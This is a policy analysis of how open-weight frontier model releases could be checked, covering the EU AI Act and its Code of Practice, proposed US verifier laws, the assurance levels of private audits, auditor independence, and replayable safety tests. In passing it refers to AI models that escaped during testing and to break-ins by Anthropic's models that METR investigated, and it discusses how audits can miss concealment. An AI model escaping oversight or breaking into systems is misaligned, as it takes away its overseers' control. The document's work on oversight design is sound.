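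Sexton, who works at the think tank Third Way, wants a law that bars the public release of any frontier model that fails its review. CAISI could make the decision, or the government could license private verification organisations to examine the developers. He acknowledges that giving the executive branch this power could lead to more interventions like the one against Fable 5, and that a slow agency could delay models for years.

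The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would rely on private verifiers but leave the power to stop a model with the Secretary of Commerce. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether the government should block it.

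This gap might be tolerable for a hosted model, because an emergency order could still make the developer switch the model off. A report that arrives 72 hours after publication is too late for open weights. Sexton also wants decisions to be temporary and reversible where possible, but with open weights only a refusal can be reversed. A law that covered open releases would have to require the developer to submit the final weights, wait for a decision, and publish exactly the files that the government had tested. It would also need a deadline and a right of appeal, so that officials could not block a model by never finishing the review.

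## European law: outside evaluators and comparison with safer models

The European Union already has much of what Sexton wants for the United States. Under its AI Act, a regulator can demand access to a model's weights, test them, and order the developer to keep the model off the market. But the Act doesn't require developers to get approval before publishing weights.

### Which models face the strictest rules

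The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and applies to any company that offers one in the EU. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The developer must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the model's training data, and keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model.

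*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, exempts open models from the technical documentation requirements if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture and usage. Constantin notes that a ban on commercial use or a limit on the number of users would disqualify a licence. xAI's licence for Grok 2 would probably fail too, because it forbids using the model to train other large models.

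The exemption stops applying when a model carries "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's text, a model does so if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities if training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission decides. The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open models, but published weights don't show how the developer tested a model, and they make a dangerous one easier to misuse.

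Computing power is a crude measure of danger. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. Each processor can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs often achieve around 40 per cent of that. The total would be about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. So the presumption probably did not cover the open release that outsiders examined most closely, unless OpenAI also used a lot of computing power to produce the training data.

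The threshold may also cover too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk rules. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years.

### What a signatory owes outside evaluators

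The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the method open. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies may choose to sign, gives the most detailed method. Signatories must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They set their own measurable risk levels and may release a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

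Besides running its own tests, the signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model for each of these risks. Evaluators must know the risk area well, have experience testing models, protect their data adequately, and agree to keep commercial secrets. They must also be free of any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A single fee may not amount to dependence, but an evaluator that earned half its income from one developer would have trouble meeting that requirement. The developer chooses the evaluator but has to explain the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

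The evaluators should get what the developer's own testers get:

- **Access:** the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's internal calculations and written reasoning.
- **Information:** the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results, as appropriate.
- **Time:** enough to design, run and analyse the tests. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most of them.
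- **Resources:** enough computing power, staff and engineering help to repeat tests and fix faults.

The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and answers without permission. These terms give evaluators much more access than METR had when it reviewed the gpt-oss tests. But because of the phrase "as appropriate", the developer could still dispute whether evaluators should get the most revealing kinds of access.

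The tests also have to draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could. Samwald and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques for doing this. Since anyone can retrain open weights, a developer that plans to publish them would find it hard to justify skipping a worst-case fine-tuning test.

A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. It can also do without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Without the second exception, a shortage of evaluators could block every release, but the exception also removes the outside check when evaluators are busiest and lets the developer decide who is qualified.

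Outside testing should continue after launch. Signatories have to give some evaluators free access to their most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. For open weights, the findings can inform only later decisions.

### When one model can vouch for another

The "similarly safe or safer" rule applies separately to each risk, so a favourable comparison in cybersecurity doesn't remove the need for outside tests in biology.

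The developer first chooses a reference model. A model qualifies if it was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. A newer model qualifies only if a full risk assessment found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received the report. In either case, there must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer also has to know the reference model well. Samwald and colleagues assume that a company knows its own models this well, but that it knows a competitor's model well enough only if it has all the information it would need to carry out a full risk assessment itself, including the weights. A model with published weights may therefore still be unusable as a reference if its maker has kept the training data and safety methods private.

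The developer then compares the two models. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the reference's, apart from a negligible margin of error or small increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, for example in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

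The result depends heavily on the margin of error. Suppose two models are equally capable and the developer runs ten independent benchmarks. Random variation would put the new model slightly ahead on about half of them, so its chance of passing, which requires being ahead on none, is about 1 in 1,000. If the developer ignores leads smaller than two standard errors, the chance of passing rises to 79 per cent. But a model that really was one standard error better on every benchmark would then pass 18 per cent of the time. Samwald and colleagues also ask for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information, but give no figure for either margin.

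If the comparison holds, the developer can skip the outside evaluators before launch and needn't give others free access afterwards. If it holds for every risk, the developer can also skip the public summary and the six-monthly updates. It still has to do its own assessment of the model and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

This closely resembles a parity condition, since both depend on a model being no more capable than one people already have. The European rule is stricter, because a powerful model that a rival publishes without any assessment can't serve as the reference. The clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, by contrast, applied precisely when a rival lacked comparable safeguards. The European rule also gives developers less, since passing excuses them from some scrutiny but doesn't by itself make a release acceptable.

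| Possible reference for an open release | Does it qualify? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's hosted version of the same model | Yes, once assessed and reported | Publication removes its filters and monitoring |
| The developer's older open model | Yes, if it predates the Code or has a report | Probably less capable |
| A rival's open model from before 10 July 2025 | Only if the developer knows enough about it | Probably less capable |
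| A rival's newer open model | Only with a report at the AI Office and enough information | The developer may know neither how the rival trained it nor whether it filed a report |

The rule also doesn't stop small increases from adding up over a series of releases. This is because a model that passes the comparison, completes its own assessment and has a report on file can apparently serve as the reference for the next one.

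If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. This is reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can add safeguards in the meantime. But if the developer has published the weights, outside evaluators might first test them six months after their release.

The Code's rule on theft is closer to an ordinary parity condition. A signatory needn't follow the security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. The downloadable model needn't have a report or have been found to pose acceptable risk, so under this rule a rival's careless release can loosen the requirements.

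### What the AI Office can do

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office can evaluate the model, after consulting a board of member states, if the developer's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

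*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for the weights, the source code and the same access as the developer's employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company doesn't learn what the testers asked. No evaluator in the earlier cases had a legal right to any of this.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This directly addresses the problem of evaluators who want repeat business. The regulation does not require the Commission to reject everyone who has had such a contract, which would leave very few candidates because developers have recently paid many of the people qualified to do the work.

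If the AI Office finds a problem, *Article 93* in the European Commission's text lets the Commission ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also make a developer's own promises binding. If xAI or Meta had offered to submit a model to an outside test as part of a settlement, the Commission could have made that offer legally binding.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's powers to do both took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of $200 billion could be fined up to $6 billion. The regulation on evaluations followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

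A developer recalling an open-weight model could only delete its own files, ask hosting sites to do the same, and warn companies that use the model. People who had already downloaded it would keep their copies and, under Apache 2.0, a licence that the developer can't revoke. Özcan and colleagues observe that the Code instead encourages safeguards before release, because monitoring open models afterwards is difficult.

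For open weights, the Commission's most useful power is one it can use before publication. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and the Commission must know about the release in time.

### Opening a one-year-old model

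Suppose a developer that signed the Code launched a model with systemic risk as a hosted service in December 2025. A year later, it wants to publish the weights because a rival released an equally capable open model in July 2026.

The developer would first try to use the rival's model as a reference. It can download the weights, but it needs to know whether the AI Office has a report on that model, and it probably lacks details of the model's training. The developer's own hosted model is a valid reference but a poor match, because the open version will have no account bans or traffic monitoring. Unless the rival cooperates, the developer will probably need outside evaluators. A public call of 20 business days, followed by another 20 for testing, would take eight weeks.

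Next, the developer must update its Model Report, the detailed account of risks and safeguards that signatories give to the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues list release strategy as a source of risk and require a new assessment before a developer puts a deliberate change to a model on the market. Publishing the weights seems to be such a change, but no clause explicitly covers opening a model that is already on the market, and a developer might argue that the model itself is the same.

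| What the developer prepares | Deadline | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model meets the computing threshold | Within two weeks, so already filed | The Commission |
| Updated Model Report, with reasons for accepting the risk, test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test | Finished before the weights go out, and sent within five business days of internal approval | The AI Office |
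| Available reports from outside evaluators | With the Model Report, where confidentiality allows | The AI Office |
| Summary of the report | No fixed date, and only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The public |
| Technical documentation | On request | The AI Office and national regulators |
| Guide to the model's abilities and limits | Kept up to date | Companies that build on the model |
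| Summary of training data | Already public | The public |

The developer decides that the risk is acceptable, and nobody else has to approve the release. The AI Office receives the developer's explanation, but this can happen after the weights are public. If managers approved the updated report on a Monday and published the weights on Tuesday, the AI Office might not get the report until the following Monday. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay.

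The Commission could still block the release if it learned of the plan early enough, through the press or from an employee. A rule requiring signatories to send the report 30 days before they publish weights would give it that chance much more reliably. The rule would add little to the eight weeks in this example, and the developer would still need no licence.

The Commission gives developers extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models launched before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Grok 3, which xAI launched in February 2025, would fall under that rule, although it might no longer qualify if xAI published a new version of its weights.

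### Meta without the Code

Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, when its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. Under Article 53, a developer that doesn't follow the Code still has to show by other adequate means that it complies, and the Commission assesses those means. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, for signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep to the Code.

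| | Signatory | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Not automatic, but Meta has to justify its own method |
| Report to the AI Office | Due by launch, with a short delay possible | No Model Report under the Code, but documents on request |
| Public summary | Where necessary for managing systemic risk | No commitment under the Code |
| AI Office's powers and fines | Apply | Apply |
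| Approval before opening weights | None | None |

Meta released Muse Spark Open in October. Assuming that the model carries systemic risk and that Meta offered it in the EU, a signatory in Meta's position would have had to use outside evaluators or tell the AI Office which exception applied. Meta's announcement named no outside tester. Meta may have given the AI Office a thorough private account, but the public has no way of knowing whether it did.

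Signing the Code would not necessarily have given the public more information on release day, because the Code sets no date for the public summary. A signatory could release the weights before publishing the summary.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reported more than thirty recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported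 that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Meta was among them.

The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. In October Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Enforcement therefore already covers the outside evaluators required by the Code. But the reported steps were requests for information, and none of these accounts describes a restriction or a recall.

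The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment of the Act, did not weaken these rules. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks the amendment's changes, shows none in the articles on systemic risk, the open-source exemption, requests for information or recalls.

Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and recommended copying UK AISI's higher pay and active recruitment. If dozens of companies file reports hundreds of pages long, a small team will have to choose which to read closely, and it should give high priority to those covering planned open releases.

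Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could cite that exclusion to resist an evaluation of a model it has never offered to anyone. The argument would be much weaker for a model that European customers have been using for a year, as they usually have when a model is awaiting a condition for the release of its weights.

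## Private auditors, and what developers would have to reveal

Neither American nor European law requires a developer to get outside approval before publishing a model's weights. A developer could still agree by contract to seek a private auditor's approval, provided it let the auditor see enough to judge whether the release condition had been met.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) is the most detailed plan for such audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits. Some of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already test models for developers. They know the work well, but their employers would gain from more demand for it.

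### What counts as an audit

The paper defines an audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. So far outsiders have mostly evaluated and seldom verified, partly because companies' claims have been too vague. A well-drafted release condition removes that obstacle by replacing a vague claim, such as "open models have caught up", with one an auditor can verify, such as "at least one open model matches the withheld one on twelve named tests".

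Brundage and his co-authors wrote mainly about closed-weight models, and they note that only part of their plan suits open ones. But a model awaiting its release condition is still closed, so an auditor can use their methods until the day of publication. They also want each finding to specify the model version, safeguards and form of deployment it covers, and to lapse when any of these changes. A favourable audit of a hosted service would therefore lapse when the developer published the weights, so the auditor would have to examine the open version separately before then.

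An auditor can also assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Developers run many versions of a model at once, including research copies and versions customized for single customers. An auditor who finds no problems with the public chatbot has learned little about a version with fewer guardrails that the company supplied to a government agency.

### The four assurance levels

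*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, the auditor usually spends a few weeks on one system. It tests several versions through an API, can switch off the safety filters, and reads some internal documents. It might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The auditor relies heavily on the company's statements and can miss abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out. This limitation is serious for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can spend as long as they like trying to draw those abilities out.

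An AAL-2 audit (moderate assurance) takes months. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, removes every safeguard, reads records of decisions, interviews staff, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. The auditor could then state that it had reproduced the developer's results and that the developer had followed its own release rules. An outsider would have needed roughly this much access to confirm Meta's claim that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds. An AAL-2 auditor can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving it.

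AAL-3, high assurance, requires much less of that trust. The auditor stays for years, has full access to the models and training data, and may examine any system or decision. It can detect most concealment and any major undisclosed training run. It still has to assume that its monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. At this level, someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit.

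AAL-4, very high assurance, is for cases where a rich and determined company might cheat, or where rival governments need to verify an agreement. Several independently chosen teams would make surprise inspections, check tamper-evident logs, and take apart sample chips to look for hidden changes. They could confirm, for example, that a company had kept to an agreed limit on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities. They might still miss a completely new method of evasion.

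In January 2026 the best outside assessments reached only AAL-1. The paper recommends that level as a minimum for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. It forecast that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and that, only with a lot of investment, AAL-3 would possibly be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels. METR's investigation of the break-ins by Anthropic's models has some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal transcripts, though it concerns incidents and not a release.

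### Confirming the developer's tests, or running different ones

The auditor's tasks have to be chosen separately from the level of assurance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, distinguishes confirmation from robustness assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In a confirmation, the assessor repeats the developer's tests, reviews their design, or examines whether the results support the developer's conclusion. In a robustness assessment, the assessor applies methods of its own choosing, including attempts to break the safeguards. Developers also hire outsiders for extra expertise or staff, which is useful but doesn't check any claim.

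METR's work on gpt-oss was mainly a review of test design. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such a review can't catch mistakes made while running the tests. Repeating the tests can catch them, and often reveals faulty code, biased scoring, or results that depend on small changes in wording. Because repetition is expensive, assessors usually concentrate on surprising results and on those close to a threshold, such as gpt-oss's biology results.

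The two sources don't discuss release conditions, but their descriptions suggest what each condition would need:

| Condition | Confirming the developer's evidence | Testing by other methods | Lowest adequate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Enough to show that the date has passed and the file is unchanged | Needed only to check that customers used the same model | AAL-1 |
| Successor | Enough, if the auditor sees which model answers customers | As for a delay | AAL-2 |
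| Parity | Useful for close results | Essential, because the developer can choose tests that favour its claim | AAL-2, with permission to retrain the model |
| Clean record | Useful for checking the count of incidents | Essential, because the developer may have searched badly | AAL-3 |

The clean-record condition needs AAL-3 because an AAL-2 auditor can miss long-running concealment and problems in systems it didn't sample. If AAL-3 is not yet feasible, no private auditor can properly certify a clean record. In the meantime, a developer could make a more modest promise, such as to publish the weights if an auditor searches the logs itself and finds no serious incident. Readers would then know that the finding depends on one search.

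### What companies have agreed to

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a White House accord on safety practices. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord's four points centre on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on the internal controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

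All the signatories except Anthropic have published open-weight models, but none of the points Duball describes concerns a decision to open weights. For example, an auditor could approve a company's monitoring without considering what happens when the company publishes a model it can no longer monitor. Meta released Muse Spark Open 16 days after signing and named no outside tester. The first audit contracts, due by the end of December, could still cover open releases if the companies choose.

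OpenAI's promises became less specific over the same period. On 12 September Sam Altman said independent evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops at OpenAI, and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. The company said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work.

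OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

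Access during training would be particularly useful before an open release. An evaluator could see which hazardous material the developer had filtered out of the data and start a worst-case fine-tuning test months before the planned release. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

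Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI dismissed them abruptly and that former colleagues are now afraid to work openly with outsiders. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Their account is one side of a dispute with their former employer. Still, an audit contract could reduce the problem by naming the staff the auditor may interview and protecting them from punishment for what they say.

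### Developers that choose and pay their auditors

Anthropic has gone furthest in paying for outside evaluation, and its contract shows how hard it is to keep the evaluator independent. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years to place evaluators inside Anthropic. That is at least $200 million a year, enough for 200 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet.

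The arrangement seems not to meet the conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, proposed the same month in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks that no AI company own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. It also asks companies to use several evaluators, and evaluators to publish their methods and the terms of their access.

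*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how staff and board members move between the Forum's member organisations, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety work. The head of Guidelight, an organisation in this circle, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

The Forum has a standard for independence, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* web page dates to December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that an evaluator could meet the standard despite having recently left the developer, receiving a job offer from it during the evaluation, or depending on a donor who owns shares in it. He also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' fear of losing access to the next model. His examples are deliberately extreme, and a gap in a rule doesn't prove that anyone has used it. But a certifier for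 open weights could easily close most of these gaps by banning job offers for a year after the finding and requiring donors to disclose their shares.

Other professions limit the share of its fees that an auditor may earn from one client, often to 10 or 15 per cent. *Frontier AI Auditing* doubts that this would work for frontier AI, where there are few clients. An auditor that earned equal fees from all six signatories of the White House accord, and had no other income, would get 16.7 per cent from each, which is above both limits. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they examine, and letting recent employees of that company take part only as specialists with a narrow task.

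These rules still leave the developer choosing its auditor and paying the bill. Several remedies would change that:

- **Pooled funding:** Developers pay into a common fund, which pays the auditor. The auditor no longer risks its fee by reporting bad news, but if the developer still chooses, it can pick someone lenient.
- **Assignment by a regulator:** The developer can't shop around. The regulator may lack the expertise to choose well, though, or may have political reasons to favour one company.
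- **Rotation:** American law makes the lead partner on a company's financial audit step aside after five years. In AI, each new auditor would need months to learn the systems, and only a handful could take a turn.
- **Liability:** An auditor that pays for its mistakes will be more careful. But a small non-profit couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and it is hard to trace harm to one set of published weights. An auditor liable only for wrong approvals would also tend to refuse whenever it was in doubt.
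- **Payment by insurers:** An insurer wants an accurate estimate because it pays the claims. This works only if the developer is liable for what strangers do with its weights and the policy covers it.

The best evidence on such reforms comes from pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which they assigned environmental auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors wrongly passed far fewer factories than auditors chosen and paid by the factories did, and the factories then polluted less. The economists changed several rules at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most, but it suggests that pooled funding works best when auditors are also assigned to factories and their work is rechecked. Measuring smoke from a chimney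 is also much easier than measuring what a model could do after someone retrains it to cause harm.

### Licensed verifiers

Independent verification organisations would be private auditors licensed by a public agency. Lawmakers would decide which risks developers must control, and each developer would hire one of several licensed organisations to check that it does. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 both provide for such organisations. Supporters hope that private organisations can hire experts and update their tests faster than a government can. Even Fathom, which campaigns for them, describes the field as still young in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. In January *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide did this work full time.

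Since developers would still choose their verifiers, much depends on how often the agency catches a lenient one. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves five models a year. If the agency thoroughly rechecks a random tenth of approvals, it has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If it rechecks half, the chance is 97 per cent. For open-weight models, the agency should recheck before the weights are published.

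The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States created to supervise accountants after the energy company Enron collapsed. It would set standards, inspect audits, and remove the accreditation of auditors that did poor work.

Meta set up its Oversight Board to review the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and funds it through a trust. The Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is an open letter to AI developers, dated 1 October. According to Sina Finance's summary (2026), the letter argues that any overseer needs a diverse membership, must not work in isolation, and must be independent of the companies it oversees. The call for diversity adds to the plans for audits, since a panel of security specialists might give little weight to users who need a model in a neglected language.

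The Board has an interest in the outcome. Its report *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says it wants to build on its role "throughout the technology industry", and Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describes it as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* says that work for another company could also bring the Board credibility and new funding. The article adds that the Board's decisions can take months and that Meta must answer its policy recommendations but needn't follow them. A body that certified open releases would need to decide faster, and its refusals would have to bind the developer.

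### What to disclose, and to whom

Auditors need to see much more than the public does, and a few results should go only to a government. For each release condition, the developer could divide the evidence like this:

| Condition | Public | Auditor | Government | May stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Date, licence and fingerprint of the weights | The weights, and access to the hosted model | Notice of the release | The weights until the date |
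| Successor | The event that counts as replacement, the retirement notice and the fingerprint | Records of which version answers customers | Notice of the release | Customers' names and the amount they use |
| Parity | Tests, rival models, required margin, overall scores and fingerprint | The model without safeguards, raw results and the means to retrain it | Detailed findings on weapons and cyberattacks | Dangerous questions and answers, and the retraining method |
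| Clean record | Definition of a serious incident, number of sessions searched, share of planted incidents found, and number and type of real ones | Logs, alerts, closed accounts and staff | Full reports of serious incidents | Users' identities and conversations, and the rules that trigger alerts |

Public disclosure alone could show whether a delay condition has been met. It could do the same for a successor condition if the promise names a public event, such as the model's withdrawal from the API. It could settle part of a parity condition, because anyone can run published tests of ordinary skills on a hosted model. But it can't settle parity in biology or hacking, where publishing the full evidence might give attackers instructions. It also can't confirm a clean record without exposing private conversations and showing people who misuse the model how to avoid detection.

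Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information from an auditor when the developer is about to release the model's weights. The weights will reveal the model's size and architecture anyway, so the developer gains little by hiding these a month earlier. Training data and methods can remain valuable secrets after release, but an auditor can inspect them on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

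The developer shouldn't be the only judge of what to redact. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a case in which METR read an unredacted safety document and then told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. A certifier could do the same for every open release. The Canadian government guide *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, recommends that evaluators be transparent by default and publish enough for others to repeat their work where feasible.

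Evaluators also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes trials of software that hides the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined demonstrated the software with Anthropic and UK AISI, but used GPT-2, an old and tiny model, instead of a frontier model, and only five rows of a public dataset instead of a confidential test. A later trial used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the method was published without a score.

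### Safety tests that the public can replay

Even with these protections, the public has to trust the auditor's account of the test. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has proposed a way for people to check it later. A developer would attach a fingerprint of the weights to the name of every version it offers, so that "version 4.5" always means the same file. It would run its safety tests in a sealed part of a processor that records every question and answer and signs the record. It would also place the model in escrow, with a rule fixed in advance for when the escrow agent publishes it.

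After publication, anyone with suitable hardware could check the fingerprint, ask the model the recorded questions again, and see whether it gave the same answers. This would expose an embarrassing answer that the developer had edited. For the replay to work, the developer has to remove the randomness from the model's choice of words and fix the order in which the processors add numbers, since tiny rounding differences can change a word and then everything after it.

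Tang would also use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could show that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. Outsiders could then check some results before the release, although producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model.

A replay can't show that the tests were hard enough. A developer could rehearse in private, choose questions that its model handles well, and then make a perfect record of an easy test, so an auditor would still have to choose or approve the questions. The full record of a biology test may also be too dangerous to publish, in which case the developer could publish only its fingerprint and give the record to the auditor.

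Tang suggests publishing the model once public models are ahead of it on every risk the developer tracks. This is a strict parity condition, so somebody still has to certify that it has been met. The replay can expose a false safety claim only after the weights are released, but the prospect of exposure gives the developer a reason to be honest at launch.

### Opening a model in stages

Some proposals would allow partial access to a model instead of requiring an all-or-nothing decision. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they have demonstrated its safety, with government safety institutes developing the thresholds and test methods. Researchers could first experiment with a risky model in a sandbox, without getting the raw weights. Credentialed researchers might then download it under rules like those that protect medical databases. Özcan and colleagues accept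 that some future models may be too dangerous to open at all.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full if the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. It should release a yellow model in stages or to vetted users, and hold back a red one. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and then more widely, before publishing the weights. The framework also calls for auditors to have full access to the weights, and for developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the form of release changes. This retesting would close the gap in the European code on opening a model that is already on the market.

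They would match the amount of scrutiny to how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model beyond that frontier would need an outside audit and the most intensive testing, one level with it would need standard tests, and one well below it would need only a light check. This saves effort, and it suits Z.AI, whose models usually trail the closed frontier. But because the frontier moves, a model can trail it and still have dangerous abilities. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models, yet it was about as capable at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted months earlier. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities should therefore apply alongside the comparison.

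Releasing a model in stages helps a certifier only if the early stages are reversible. A developer can close a sandbox after a bad finding, but it can't be sure of recovering weights it has sent to researchers. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and about a week later someone posted them online. A certifier should therefore finish the worst-case fine-tuning test while the model is still in the sandbox, and treat the first download by an outsider as the public release.
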